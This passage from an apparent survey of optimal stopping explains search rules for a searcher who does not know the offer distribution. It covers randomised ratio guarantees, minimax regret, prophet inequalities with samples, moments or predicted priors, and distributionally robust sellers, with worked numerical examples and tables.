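The fraction on the right is always at least 1/2, so the share is at least 1/4. The calculation does not depend on what she has seen before, so the guarantee holds after every history.

The worst environments for this rule contain an enormous offer that hardly ever comes. In the limit, her share is k(1 − k), where 1 − k accounts for the risk that she stops before the enormous offer arrives and k for the delay in taking it afterwards. This product is at most 1/4. If offers have no upper limit, an even larger one may always follow, so no rule based only on the best offer in hand can guarantee more than 1/4. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk claimed the same for rules that use the whole history in an August 2020 draft, but they withdrew the claim in the November version and left the question open.

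### An upper limit on offers

If the searcher knows the highest possible offer, she can usually guarantee much more. Let x be x0 divided by that highest offer. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk begin with environments that produce at most one value above x0. For example, a house hunter may want one particular kind of flat without knowing whether any are for sale. The searcher should stop as soon as she sees an offer above x0, since nothing better can follow. She only has to choose q, the probability of giving up in each round while x0 is still the best she has.

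Two environments determine the answer. In one, no offer ever beats x0. The best rule takes x0 at once, and she gets a share k of it, with k defined as before. In the other, each draw produces the highest possible offer with probability σ and is otherwise worthless. Let s = δσ/(1 − δ + δσ), so that the best payoff there is s times the highest offer. Her share of it is

((1 − s)kx + (1 − k)s)/(s(1 − sk)).

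The value of s that is worst for her brings this down to (k√x + √((1 − k)(1 − kx)))². As k rises, her share in the first environment grows and her share in the second shrinks, so the best k makes them equal. The solution is

k = 1/2 + (x + √(x(x + 8)))/8,

and this is also the guaranteed share. To achieve it, she stops with probability q = k(1 − δ)/(1 − δk) in each round.

Suppose the outside option is 1, the highest possible offer is 6 and δ is 0.9. Then x is 1/6, the square root is 7/6 and k is 2/3. She gives up with probability 1/6 in each round and secures two thirds of the best payoff.

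| Chance of a 6 on each draw | Best payoff | Payoff of her rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1/45 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/9 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 1/2 | 4.91 | 3.87 | 0.788 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 4.67 | 0.864 |

The two worst environments are those with no 6 and with a 6 in one draw out of nine. A 6 on every draw is less harmful, because she will probably take at least one draw before she gives up. If the chance is 1/45, searching is worth exactly as much as stopping, so she loses nothing by tossing a coin to choose between them.

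The guarantee does not depend on δ as long as x is at most δ²/(2 − δ). A more patient searcher gives up less readily, but her patience also raises the best rule's payoff, and the two effects cancel. With x = 1/6, the condition holds for any δ of at least 0.5. For lower δ, the environment that would hurt her most needs a chance σ above 1, which is impossible. The worst case is then a 6 on every draw, and she can secure a larger share. With δ = 0.3, she secures 0.716. Once δ is 1/6 or less, no offer is worth waiting for, and she gets the full best payoff by stopping at once.

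### When any distribution is possible

The rule for a single better value fails if there may be several. A searcher following it stops when she draws a 1.01, even if almost every other offer is a 6. She then gets 1.01 when she could have had about 5.4, which is hardly a larger share of the best achievable payoff than if she had never searched.

She therefore has to randomise after better offers too. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's rule for general environments has the same target share k as before. Let v be the best offer in hand divided by the highest possible offer. The rule stops for certain if v is at least k, and otherwise with probability

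(1 − δ)(1 − k)/((1 − δ)(1 − k) + (√k − √v)²).

In the example, this is 1/6 with 1 in hand, 0.368 with 2 and 0.736 with 3. With 4 or more in hand, she has at least two thirds of the highest possible offer, so she can stop. The rule guarantees two thirds of the best achievable payoff against every distribution on the range from 0 to 6. Allowing many possible values instead of one does not lower this guarantee, because the two environments that set the limit are still the worst.

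This holds if x0 is not too small a fraction of the highest offer. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk prove that the critical fraction lies between 1/90 and 7/100, and they calculate it numerically as 0.0112, or about 1/89. At that fraction, the guarantee is already 0.539. Below it, an offer of intermediate size becomes the worse case for the searcher, and they have no formula for the best guarantee.

The August draft by Schlag and Zapechelnyuk has a different rule with the same initial guarantee when x is at least 1/6. The searcher treats the best offer in hand as her new outside option and reapplies the formula for a single better value. The guaranteed share in the table below is what each rule secures from that point on.

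| Best offer in hand | November rule: chance of stopping | Guaranteed share | August rule: chance of stopping | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.667 | 0.231 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.736 | 0.667 | 0.313 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.741 | 0.432 | 0.884 |

The August rule is better here because its guarantee grows as offers improve. A searcher who solved the problem afresh after every improvement would also end up following this rule. For an outside option between about 1/89 and 1/6 of the highest offer, only the November rule reaches the best initial guarantee, but a searcher who started with it would be tempted to replace it as soon as she received a better offer. Both rules need a calculation for each offer. A 2016 draft by Schlag and Zapechelnyuk proposes a simpler rule, in which the probability of stopping rises linearly with the best offer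 so far.

### Why a rule without coin tosses fails

No deterministic rule has a higher worst-case ratio than not searching at all, provided the highest offer is worth waiting a round for. If every draw so far has been worthless, a deterministic rule either stops after some fixed number of such draws or never stops. If it never stops, it earns nothing in the environment where all offers are worthless, so its ratio is 0. If it stops, the searcher takes x0, but the next offer might be almost certain to be the highest possible one. The best rule would then earn δ times the highest offer, so the searcher's share is x0 divided by that amount. In the example this is 1/5.4, or 0.185, the same ratio as taking x0 without searching.

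A Bayesian compares the best offer in hand with the expected payoff of continuing and takes the larger. She can randomise only if the two are equal, and a slight change in her prior breaks the tie. Bayes rules are therefore deterministic for almost all priors, and Schlag and Zapechelnyuk conclude that they almost never attain the best ratio. One exception is a searcher who is certain that each draw is worth 6 with probability 1/45 and nothing otherwise. While she holds the 1, she is always indifferent between stopping and continuing. Giving up with probability 1/6 is therefore a Bayes rule for her, but so is every other way of choosing when to give up. Similarly, every mixture was a Bayes rule at the prior of 1/7 in the opening example.

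The result depends heavily on requiring a guarantee after every history. If 99% of offers are 6s and the rest are worthless, the probability of four worthless draws in a row is one in a hundred million. The criterion still gives this case full weight, because every possible history counts equally, however unlikely it is. For the same reason, the searcher never learns from her failures. A run of worthless offers rules out only environments that could not have produced it, and for each of these there is a nearly identical environment that could have.

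Simple deterministic rules do well if we judge them only at the start. In the example with a single better value, the searcher can draw up to four offers, stopping as soon as one beats the 1 and taking the 1 if none does. She always gets at least 0.9⁴, or 0.656. In environments where searching is worthwhile, her share of the best payoff never falls below 0.717. The rule therefore guarantees 0.656 of the best payoff from the start, almost as much as the rule that randomises in every round. It is also a Bayes rule, for example for someone who assigns a probability of 0.28 to the environment where one draw in nine is a 6 and otherwise expects only worthless offers.

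| Rule | Payoff if no 6 ever comes | Payoff if the chance of a 6 is 1/9 | Guaranteed share at the start | Guaranteed share after every history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 1 at once | 1 | 1 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Draw up to 4 offers | 0.656 | 2.18 | 0.656 | 0.185 |
| Toss a coin once between up to 3 and up to 4 | 0.693 | 2.08 | 0.686 | 0.185 |
| Draw up to 12 offers | 0.282 | 2.86 | 0.282 | 0.185 |
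| Give up with probability 1/6 each round | 0.667 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A single coin toss before the search raises the initial guarantee above two thirds, but only if the searcher commits to the result. After four failures she has to take the 1, although she would continue with probability 5/6 if she applied the criterion afresh. Which column matters depends on whether she can make that commitment. Malladi (2026), in *Robustness in Search and Experimentation*, similarly distinguishes choosing an institution or policy that nobody can soon revise from making decisions that one can adapt as one learns. A shopper's decisions are usually of the second kind. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk describe the best rule with commitment as an unsolved problem in their general model.

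### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can object that randomizing never raises her expected payoff. If she thinks the two worst environments in the example are equally likely, her Bayes rule is to draw up to 12 offers. Each failure lowers her estimate of the chance of a 6, and after the twelfth it is too low to justify another draw. This rule has an expected payoff of 1.57, compared with 1.33 for giving up with probability 1/6 in each round, so the guarantee lowers her expected payoff by about 15%.

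Schlag and Zapechelnyuk accept this, but reply that the same rule limits the loss under every prior at once. In each environment, it earns at least two thirds of what the best rule for that environment would earn. Under any prior, its expected payoff is therefore at least two thirds of what a searcher who knew the environment would expect, and so at least two thirds of what a Bayesian who doesn't know it could expect. The bound holds even if all the offers depend on a common unknown factor, such as the state of the labour market, because a prior over environments can represent this dependence. It also limits the value of information, since learning the true distribution could raise the searcher's expected payoff by at most half.

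In the August draft, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk imagine a chief executive who has to defend a search before a board of directors. Each director has a different prior and updates it as offers come in. At every point, each director expects the executive's rule to earn at least two thirds of what the director's own rule would earn from then on. A deterministic rule cannot achieve this, because after a long enough run of failures some director would be almost sure that stopping, or continuing, was a serious mistake.

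This is close to Savage's defence of minimax regret as a compromise within a group, and it has the same weakness for someone deciding alone. If she has a prior she trusts, the objections of imaginary directors are no reason to sacrifice 15%. Without such a prior, she can learn something from the bound that she could not learn from a Bayesian calculation, but the bound applies only before each toss. Suppose the chance of a 6 is 1/9 and the result of the first toss leads her to give up. She gets 1, when the best rule would have earned 3 on average, and a director who has seen the toss has good reason to complain.

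### Search by minimax regret

Measuring the loss as a difference instead of a share makes the searcher more persistent. In the example with a single better value, the rule that minimizes maximum regret after every history has a largest regret of about 0.58 and gives up with probability about 0.067 in each round, compared with 0.167 for the ratio rule. A missed 6 counts for more when losses are in absolute units, as in the example that opened the comparison of criteria. But minimizing maximum regret requires an upper limit on offers, because otherwise the possible loss from stopping is infinite.

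Earlier models of search by minimax regret allowed only one decision, so they did not address what happens after several draws. In 2011, Dirk Bergemann and Karl Schlag studied a searcher with two periods, no search cost and no recall, as in many models of job search. Alexei Parakhonyak and Anton Sobolev (2015, also a chapter of Sobolev's 2018 *Essays on Consumer Search*) added a search cost and recall. Their consumer sees one shop's price for free, then either buys or pays to see all the other prices at once, as on a comparison website.

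Suppose she sees a price of 50, the comparison costs 10 and she believes no shop would charge less than 10. If she buys and another shop charges 10, she has lost 30, which is the 40 she could have saved less the cost of looking. If she looks and finds nothing cheaper, she has lost 10. Let b be the probability that she buys. Her regret is 30b in the first case and 10(1 − b) in the second, and the two are equal at b = 1/4, where both are 7.5. In general, she buys with probability

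search cost/(price − lowest possible price),

or for certain if the price is so low that looking cannot pay. She is less likely to buy as the price rises, so she has no reservation price that separates prices she accepts from prices she refuses.

This is again an equaliser rule that is also a Bayes rule. If she believed that another shop charged 10 with probability 1/4, and that otherwise none was cheaper than 50, buying and looking further would both cost her 50 on average. This least favourable prior depends on the price she has seen. After a price of 30, the probability of finding a price of 10 would have to be 1/2. A Bayesian could hold such beliefs only if a lower first price made her more optimistic about the other prices.

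A regret minimiser who searches shop by shop might abandon her plan after seeing a few prices, as Takashi Hayashi pointed out in 2009. For this reason, Parakhonyak and Sobolev restrict the searcher to a single decision, and earlier regret models assume that she commits to her plan. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk avoid the need for commitment by applying the criterion again after every history.

The consumer's ignorance can also affect prices. If firms know that she searches in this way, Sobolev and Parakhonyak find that they charge different prices even when every consumer has to pay to search. In Peter Diamond's 1971 model, by contrast, all firms charge the monopoly price and nobody searches. With two firms, the average price is also lower than in a comparable model where consumers know the distribution of prices, because uninformed consumers search more. In the cases Sobolev and Parakhonyak calculate,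 a single consumer who knew the distribution would save no more than a few per cent. Some consumers are still worse off than in the market with informed buyers, because the extra searching can cost them more than they save from lower prices.

### A searcher who re-solves the problem and learns

Schlag and Sobolev study re-optimisation in a follow-up paper, and Sobolev's thesis contains an early version. Their searcher chooses her chance of stopping anew in each round, taking into account what she will do later. Offers are worth either 0 or 1, and her initial estimate of how often a 1 comes up suggests that searching is not worthwhile. She gives this estimate a weight of at least w and leaves open which prior applies to the rest. After each draw, she compares her expected payoff with that of Bayesians whose priors fit this description, and minimises the largest difference.

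All of these Bayesians give some weight to the discouraging estimate, so each failure makes them more pessimistic, and eventually they would all stop. The searcher's own chance of stopping therefore rises with each failure until it reaches 1. Suppose the outside option is worth 0.2, δ is 0.8 and the initial estimate is that a 1 never comes up.

| Weight on the initial estimate | Failures after which she stops for certain | Largest loss |
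|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 | 0.085 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.067 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.048 |

As w approaches 0, the chance of stopping becomes the same in every round, and she no longer learns from failures. A little trust in a prior is thus enough to restore learning, although she still randomises. The exact rule requires backward induction, but a much simpler one does nearly as well if she can commit to it. With w = 0.4, she stops with probability 1/7 at the start, 2/7 after one failure, and so on, until she is certain to stop after six. Her largest loss is again about 0.067.

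This improvement does not fully carry over to offers that can take many different values. Sobolev and Schlag show that after some histories, the largest loss is almost as large as it would be without any initial information. An offer that the initial estimate made very unlikely can lead a Bayesian in the comparison group to abandon that estimate, much as a quote of 2 changed the beliefs of Rothschild's buyer, so the searcher again faces the full range of environments.

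Recall matters for the other guarantees too. Without it, a searcher who continues after a good offer may lose that offer altogether, whereas in Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's model she loses only from the delay. They leave open how large a share she could secure without recall, and what happens if each draw costs a fixed amount or offers are not independent draws from one distribution.

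## Unknown distributions judged against the best offer in hindsight

Computer scientists who measure a searcher against the best offer in hindsight usually assume that she has no recall, sees a fixed number n of offers and loses nothing by waiting. They call the expected value of the best of the n offers the prophet benchmark, because only someone who foresaw every offer could be sure of taking the best one.

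Even a searcher who knows all the distributions cannot match the prophet. Suppose the first offer is certain to be 1, and the second is 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. Every rule earns 1 on average, while the prophet earns 1.99. This example is close to the worst case, because Krengel, Sucheston and Garling showed in the 1970s that a searcher who knows the distributions of independent offers can always earn at least half of the prophet's average.

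If all the offers come from one known distribution, she can secure about 0.745. Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi (2026), in *Optimal single threshold stopping rules and sharp prophet inequalities*, give the constant as 1/(1 + α), where α solves

∫ 1/(y − y ln y + α) dy = 1,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This makes α about 0.341. Most familiar distributions are much kinder. With ten offers uniform between 0 and 1, the best rule earns 0.861 on average and the prophet 0.909, a share of 95%. If all offers lie between 0 and 1, the best rule's shortfall from the prophet is never more than about 0.111.

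### Why the share falls to 1/e when the distribution is unknown

A searcher who knows nothing about the distribution can still use the cutoff rule. Independent draws from one distribution arrive in random order, so the rule selects the best of the n values with probability at least 1/e, whatever those values are. Its expected payoff is therefore at least 1/e, or about 0.368, of the benchmark.

Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2021) prove in *Prophet Inequalities for Independent and Identically Distributed Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* that no rule can guarantee a higher share in a long sequence, even though this argument gives no credit for a good offer that isn't the best and makes no use of what early offers reveal about later ones. The cutoff rule therefore gives the best guarantee for expected value as well as for the chance of picking the best offer.

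The proof uses an environment in which only the best offer is worth having. In the paper's 2018 version, each offer is a jackpot with probability 1/n² and otherwise one of n³ equally likely ordinary values. The jackpot is worth at least n³ times the largest ordinary value. With ten offers, a jackpot appears in about 9.6% of sequences and is worth at least a thousand times any other offer. Ordinary offers therefore make up only about 1% of the benchmark, and the searcher's performance depends almost entirely on taking the jackpot when it comes.

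The searcher cannot rely on size to recognise the jackpot. If she accepts any offer a thousand times better than everything before it, she can be fooled by ordinary values that are themselves more than a thousandfold apart, because every record then looks like a jackpot. By a Ramsey argument like the one for known moments, every rule has a set of values on which it behaves almost like a rank-based rule. Correa and colleagues take both the ordinary values and the jackpot from that set. Her rule then treats the jackpot much like any other record, and in a long sequence she takes it with probability at most about 1/e.

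A searcher who knew this distribution would wait for the jackpot and earn almost as much as the prophet. The limit of 1/e therefore also applies when the benchmark is the best rule for the true environment. The cutoff rule achieves 1/e against this benchmark too, since the best rule never earns more than the prophet. In the worst environment, knowing the distribution would raise the searcher's payoff by a factor of almost e, which is more than the fall from 0.745 to 0.368 suggests.

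### What past offers add

Suppose the searcher has also seen k earlier draws from the same distribution, which she could not accept. Each of the n offers beats all k samples with probability 1/(k + 1), so on average n/(k + 1) of them do. With 1,000 offers and 10 samples, about 91 offers beat every sample, so beating them all is weak evidence that an offer is the best. With 1,000 samples, about one offer beats them all. Correa and colleagues prove that if the number of samples is a vanishing share of n, the guarantee stays at 1/e.

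With n − 1 samples, they guarantee 1 − 1/e, or 0.632, by a simple rule. Before each offer, the searcher pools the samples with the offers she has already rejected, picks n − 1 of these values at random and accepts the new offer if it beats them all. The chosen values behave like n − 1 fresh samples. Each offer she reaches is therefore the best of n independent draws with probability 1/n, and when she accepts one, its expected value equals the benchmark. Her share is simply the probability that she accepts anything, which is

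1 − (1 − 1/n)^n.

This guarantee is 0.651 for ten offers and falls towards 0.632 as the number of offers grows. No rule with n samples can guarantee more than ln 2, about 0.693, when the sequence of offers is long. The table gives guarantees that Correa and colleagues reported in 2021, including those from follow-up work.

| Samples | Guaranteed share of the prophet benchmark |
|---|---|
| None | 0.368 |
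| n/10 | 0.405 |
| n/2 | 0.545 |
| n | 0.635 |
| A large multiple of n | close to 0.745 |

Correa and colleagues needed about n² samples to come close to 0.745. *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples* (2019) reduced this to a constant multiple of n, where the constant depends on how close the searcher wants to get. The samples help her even if they include no exceptionally high value, because she can learn from them which values are common and so recognize that an offer far above those is rare.

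When the offers come from different unknown distributions, a single sample from each is enough to match the guarantee for known distributions. In *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set of Samples*, Wang (2018) proves that a searcher who accepts the first offer above the best sample secures half the expected value of the best offer in hindsight.

One proof that this works pairs each offer with its sample. Either value of a pair is equally likely to be the offer. The proof then ranks all the offers and samples together, from the top. The prophet gets the i-th value if it is an offer and the i − 1 values above it are samples, which has probability 1/2^i as long as these values all come from different pairs. The searcher gets at least the i-th value if the top i values are offers and the next is a sample, which has probability 1/2^(i + 1), or half as much. The calculation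 changes at the first value whose partner ranks above it, but she still gets at least half the prophet's expected payoff. *Threshold Dynamics and Correlated Prophet Inequalities* (2026) gives a different proof, based on how the expected payoff changes with the threshold.

If the different offers arrive in random order, or the searcher can choose the order, she can guarantee more than half of the expected value of the best offer. *Prophet Inequalities Require Only a Constant Number of Samples* (2023) shows that in these cases she can get as close as she likes to the best guarantee for known distributions with a fixed number of samples per distribution.

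### Moments of each offer and the value of the best

A searcher may have summary figures, such as moments, instead of samples. José Correa, Andrés Cristi and three co-authors proved in 2026 that if m offers can have different distributions, a searcher who knows every moment of each distribution is still guaranteed only a share of order 1/log m of the best offer in hindsight. Cristi and colleagues give another proof, using an environment that changes at a hidden point.

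The construction uses two kinds of distribution with identical moments. For any n, an offer of the first kind is nearly always 1 but has a chance of about 2/(3n) of being 3n. An offer of the second kind is nearly always 3. Both kinds also produce enormous values, but so rarely that they hardly affect expected payoffs. The offers come in blocks of 10, 20, 40 and so on, with n equal to the size of the block. All offers up to the end of some block are of the first kind, and all later offers are of the second.

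Each block before the switch has roughly an even chance of containing a large offer, worth 30 in the first block, 60 in the second and 120 in the third. Suppose the searcher sees a 30 in the first block. She should take it if the switch comes next, because almost every later offer is a 3, but she should wait for a far larger offer if the switch comes much later. She can't tell which case she is in, because the moments and the offers she has seen so far are the same in both.

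To do well wherever the switch is, she would need a good chance of stopping in every block, but her chances of stopping add up to at most 1. The shares of the benchmark she earns, summed over all possible switch points, total less than 5, however many blocks there are. With 16 blocks, or about 655,000 offers, at least one share is therefore below 0.32. The number of blocks grows with the logarithm of the number of offers, which is why the bound is of order 1/log m.

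With one sample from each distribution, she would almost always see the switch before she started, as a run of 1s followed by a run of 3s. This is why she can guarantee half of the benchmark with a single set of samples but cannot guarantee any fixed share of it with an infinite list of moments.

Most of the moments are also unnecessary. The abstract of the seminar talk *Prophet Inequalities with Moment Knowledge* explains that knowing only the means guarantees a share of order 1/log m. The guarantee improves to order 1/log log m if the distributions have a monotone hazard rate, which rules out tails heavier than an exponential distribution's. It becomes a fixed share if the moments grow slowly enough and the searcher knows on the order of log m of them.

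The expected value of the best offer is a far more useful summary. *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities* (2026) considers a searcher who knows only this value. If the offers all come from one distribution, she can get close to 0.745 of it on average, although no schedule of thresholds fixed in advance can guarantee more than 0.742. A simple schedule guarantees 0.69. After a fraction t of the offers has passed, she accepts any offer worth at least 1 − t times the expected best. For example, if the expected best is 100, she accepts any offer of at least 50 halfway through.

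Even when offers come from different distributions and arrive in random order, a rule that uses only the expected value of the best offer can guarantee 0.6902 of that value. The previous record was 0.688, for rules that used the full distributions. A seller who has kept only the highest bid from each past sale can estimate the expected best offer, while detailed statistics on individual bids may be much less useful for deciding when to stop.

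### Maximising the lowest payoff with a known mean and variance

The same kind of summary leads to a different rule if the searcher cares about her payoff itself. Kleer and van Leeuwaarden (2022), in *Optimal Stopping Theory for a Distributionally Robust Seller*, study a seller who receives n independent bids and wants the highest guaranteed expected payoff. For each bid she knows a set of possible distributions. Let T(i) be the guaranteed value of continuing after bid i. Then T(n) = 0, and

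T(i) = lowest expected value of the larger of T(i + 1) and bid i + 1,

where the lowest is over the possible distributions of bid i + 1. She accepts bid i if it is at least T(i), and no randomised rule guarantees more.

If she knows only the mean, her worst case is the same as for a job seeker who knows only the mean wage, so every threshold before the last bid equals the mean. Knowing the variance as well does not help, because bids can almost always be just below the mean and very rarely be enormous, with the rare bids supplying all the variance. Even with a million bids, she can guarantee no more than she would by taking the first.

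An upper limit on bids makes the variance informative. Frans Boshuizen and Theodore Hill found the thresholds for this case in 1992. With mean μ, variance σ² and upper limit L,

T(i) = μ + (σ²/μ) × (1 − (1 − μ/L)^(n − 1 − i)).

Suppose the mean is 100, the standard deviation 50 and the limit 400. With ten bids, the seller starts with a threshold of 122.5. The threshold falls to 111 for the seventh bid, 106 for the eighth and 100 for the ninth, and she accepts the tenth whatever it is. This guarantees 123 on average. If the bids are uniform with that mean and standard deviation, she earns 153, compared with 163 for a seller who knows the distribution.

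The seller's worst-case distribution changes from bid to bid. For the ninth bid, it puts probability 0.917 on 100, 0.063 on 0 and 0.021 on 400. Early in a long sequence, it approaches a distribution with probability 0.8 on 125 and 0.2 on 0. The seller acts like a Bayesian with these changing beliefs, in line with Riedel's theorem.

Kleer and van Leeuwaarden also replace the variance with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a bid from the mean. The seller then needs no upper limit on the bids. A bid of about σ/√p that arrives with a tiny probability p can account for the whole variance, but it adds only about σ√p to the average distance. For the uniform bids in the example, the average distance is 43.3, and the thresholds in a long sequence start near 128.

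Randomising does not help this seller. Accepting a bid of 110 pays 110 in every environment, so she only has to compare it with the lowest value that continuing can have, and a mixture of the two cannot beat the larger. If she were instead judged by her share of the best offer in hindsight, accepting 110 would do badly in an environment where a bid of 400 was likely to follow, and continuing would do badly where only poor bids followed. Randomising could then help, as it does in Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's model.

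The seller's rule also depends on her knowing that the bids are independent. Kleer and Noordenbos (2025), in *Bayesian Optimal Stopping with Maximum Value Knowledge*, let bids depend on each other in any way and assume that she knows only the distribution of the highest one. Her best deterministic rule is then a single threshold p, chosen to maximise

p × (probability that the highest bid is at least p).

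If the highest bid is uniform between 0 and 100, the threshold is 50 and the guaranteed payoff is 25, half the benchmark. Randomising usually raises the guarantee, because the present bid now carries information about later ones, and an opponent can exploit a fixed threshold with rising sequences of bids. But the gain is at most the expected highest bid divided by n, or 0.5 in this example with n = 100 bids.

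### Committing to a class of tails

The 1/e limit comes from an environment with a jackpot whose probability shrinks as the number of offers grows. If the distribution instead stays fixed as the number of offers grows, a searcher may do much better. *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution* (Goldenshluger and Zeevi, 2019) shows that for many distributions, the ratio of her expected payoff to the prophet's approaches 1.

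Their rule uses only ranks, without estimating the distribution, and maximises the probability of taking one of the k best offers, a problem that Sabir Gusein-Zade solved in 1966. In a long sequence, once k is large, each increase of k by one cuts the probability of failure by about 28%. A larger k also lets in worse offers, so k has to grow slowly with n. The loss is at most the expected gap between the best offer and the (k + 1)-th best, plus the probability of failure times the expected gap between the (k + 1)-th best and the worst.

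The first gap becomes negligible for light-tailed distributions, such as the normal and the exponential, and for distributions with an upper limit whose tails end regularly, such as the uniform. It does not become negligible for heavy-tailed distributions. For example, if the chance that an offer exceeds x is 1/x², the average value of the second-best offer is half that of the best, however many offers there are.

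For heavy tails, no rule's share of the benchmark approaches 1, even when the searcher knows the distribution. With the 1/x² tail, such a searcher earns only about 80% of the benchmark in a long sequence, because they can't foresee later offers.

For a guarantee over a whole class of light-tailed distributions, Goldenshluger and Zeevi restrict how quickly the tail can rise. Let U(t) be the value that an offer exceeds with probability 1/t. Their main condition is

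U(tx)/U(t) − 1 ≤ A × ln x/(ln t)^β

for large enough t and x, with A and β fixed. An exponential distribution satisfies it with A = β = 1. The value that one offer in 10,000 exceeds is then a third higher than the value that one in 1,000 exceeds. The jackpot environments violate the condition, because their tails jump by a factor of at least n³. Within the classes they study, the rule's relative loss shrinks almost as fast as for someone who knows the distribution. It is slower by a factor of only ln n or ln ln ln n, depending on the type of tail.

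These rates describe very long sequences. In shorter ones, using the offers' values still helps. With 100 offers from an exponential distribution, the cutoff rule earns about 63% of the benchmark. Aiming for one of the best two offers earns 70%, and aiming for one of the best three earns 73%. A searcher who knows the distribution earns 89%. A Bayesian who is sure the distribution is exponential but doesn't know its mean can learn the mean from the offers, as in the normal family, and recover much of that difference.

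A Bayesian who commits to one of these classes benefits mainly because the rest of her prior matters less as the sequence gets longer. Her Bayes rule's average payoff lies between those of Goldenshluger and Zeevi's rule and the prophet, and these bounds nearly meet in a long enough sequence, as they did for the normal family. A poor choice of weights within the class can therefore make little difference to the payoff she could expect from an optimal rule. She still has to choose the class, and she can learn little about it from the offers. A jackpot with probability 1/n² per offer does not appear in about n − 1 out of n sequences of length n, so she will usually see nothing that contradicts a light tail.

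If she is wrong about the tail, aiming for offers just short of the best protects her less than the cutoff rule does. In the jackpot environment, a rule that aims for one of the best two secures about 0.342 of the benchmark in a long sequence, compared with 0.368 for the cutoff rule. She could also keep a definite prior and limit the damage if it is wrong. *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach.

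## Rules that use a prior and survive its being wrong

Suppose a seller expects ten bids and has a forecast that they are independent and uniform between 0 and 100. To maximize her expected payoff under this forecast, she accepts the first bid only if it is at least 85, lowers this threshold with each bid, and accepts the tenth whatever it is. If the forecast is right, she earns 86.1 on average, which is 95% of the expected best bid.

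If the forecast is wrong, her share can fall to about a tenth. Suppose the bids are between 90 and 100, except that one in a thousand is worth 10 million. She takes the first bid, so she gets 10 million only if that bid comes first. Or suppose nearly all bids are worthless and a few are worth 40. She passes over every 40 unless it comes last. With n bids, her share in cases like these is about 1/n, so her rule guarantees almost nothing when n is large.

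With ten bids, the cutoff rule always secures at least 0.399 of the expected best bid. But it doesn't use the forecast, and if the forecast is right, the seller earns only 72.5 on average.

Bai and colleagues study how far a single rule can benefit from a correct prior while still protecting against a wrong one. The searcher receives a predicted distribution, and the offers are independent draws from a true distribution that may match it or be completely different. A rule's consistency is the share of the benchmark, again the best offer in hindsight, that it guarantees when the prediction is correct. Its robustness is the share it guarantees whatever the prediction and the truth are. In a long sequence, the cutoff rule's consistency and robustness are both 0.368. The best rules for a known distribution have a robustness of 0 and a consistency of 0.745 for expected value, or 0.580 for the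 chance of picking the best offer.

The searcher could toss a coin at the start to decide which rule to follow, but this only averages the guarantees. With a fair coin, her consistency for expected value is 0.556 and her robustness is 0.184.

### A rule with three phases

Under Bai and colleagues' rule, the searcher accepts only records. Each offer has a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which a searcher who sees offers one by one can simulate by drawing n random times and sorting them. She accepts nothing until a time λ1. Between λ1 and a later time λ2, she accepts a record only if it meets a threshold that is based on the prediction and falls over time. After λ2, she accepts any record.

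To guarantee a chance β of picking the best offer, she sets λ1 and λ2 to the two solutions of

−λ ln λ = β.

The left side is the success probability of a cutoff rule that skips the first fraction λ of a long sequence. For β = 1/3, the solutions are 0.220 and 0.538. With these values, a seller who wants the best of ten bids and forecasts that they are uniform between 0 and 100 rejects every bid before time 0.220. Between times 0.220 and 0.538, she accepts a record bid only if it exceeds a threshold that falls from about 89 to 83. From time 0.538, she accepts any record bid.

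If every bid is above 100, every record passes the middle threshold, so she uses a cutoff rule that starts at 0.220. If every bid is below 50, no record passes it, and her cutoff rule starts at 0.538. She wins with probability at least 1/3 in both cases.

No other error can do more harm. For any fixed set of values in random order, raising the best offer's position in the predicted distribution can only help her, because it makes her more likely to accept that offer, while raising any other offer's position can only hurt her, because she might accept that one first. The best offer cannot be in a lower position than the others, so the worst prediction puts them all in the same position. They then all start to pass the threshold at the same moment, so she is using a cutoff rule that starts somewhere between λ1 and λ2. Over that interval, −λ ln λ is lowest at the ends, where it equals β. The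 guarantee therefore holds for any values, and it also applies to expected value.

For the chance of picking the best offer, Bai and colleagues find the consistency exactly. In a long sequence it is

β + ∫∫ e^(−0.804t/(1 − s))/t dt ds,

where t runs from s to 1 and s from λ1 to λ2. No rule of this form does better on both counts.

| Chance of the best if the prediction is wrong | Middle phase | Chance if it is right | Chance if right, using a coin toss |
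|---|---|---|---|
| 0.368 | none | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 0.333 | 0.220 to 0.538 | 0.482 | 0.388 |
| 0.250 | 0.116 to 0.699 | 0.538 | 0.436 |
| 0.200 | 0.079 to 0.772 | 0.553 | 0.465 |
| 0.100 | 0.028 to 0.894 | 0.571 | 0.522 |
| 0 | the whole search | 0.580 | 0.580 |

A small move away from either extreme gains more than it loses. A searcher who lowers her guarantee from 0.368 to 0.333 gains 0.114 if the prediction is right. This is because −λ ln λ is almost flat near its peak at 1/e, so adding a short middle phase hardly lowers the guarantee. At the other extreme, a searcher who trusts the prediction can obtain a guarantee of 0.1 and lose less than one percentage point if the prediction is right. She does this by ignoring the first 2.8% of the search and taking any record in the last 10.6%.

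### When the goal is expected value

Accepting only records can lower a searcher's expected payoff, though it doesn't reduce her chance of getting the best offer. A seller who knows that ten bids are uniform between 0 and 100 should take a ninth bid of 60 even if she has already rejected an 80. Bai and colleagues' rule would reject the 60 because it is not a record. They keep the restriction because without it, a searcher whose prediction is far too low would take the first offer she is allowed to accept. It is still open whether any rule that accepts only records can reach a consistency of 0.745.

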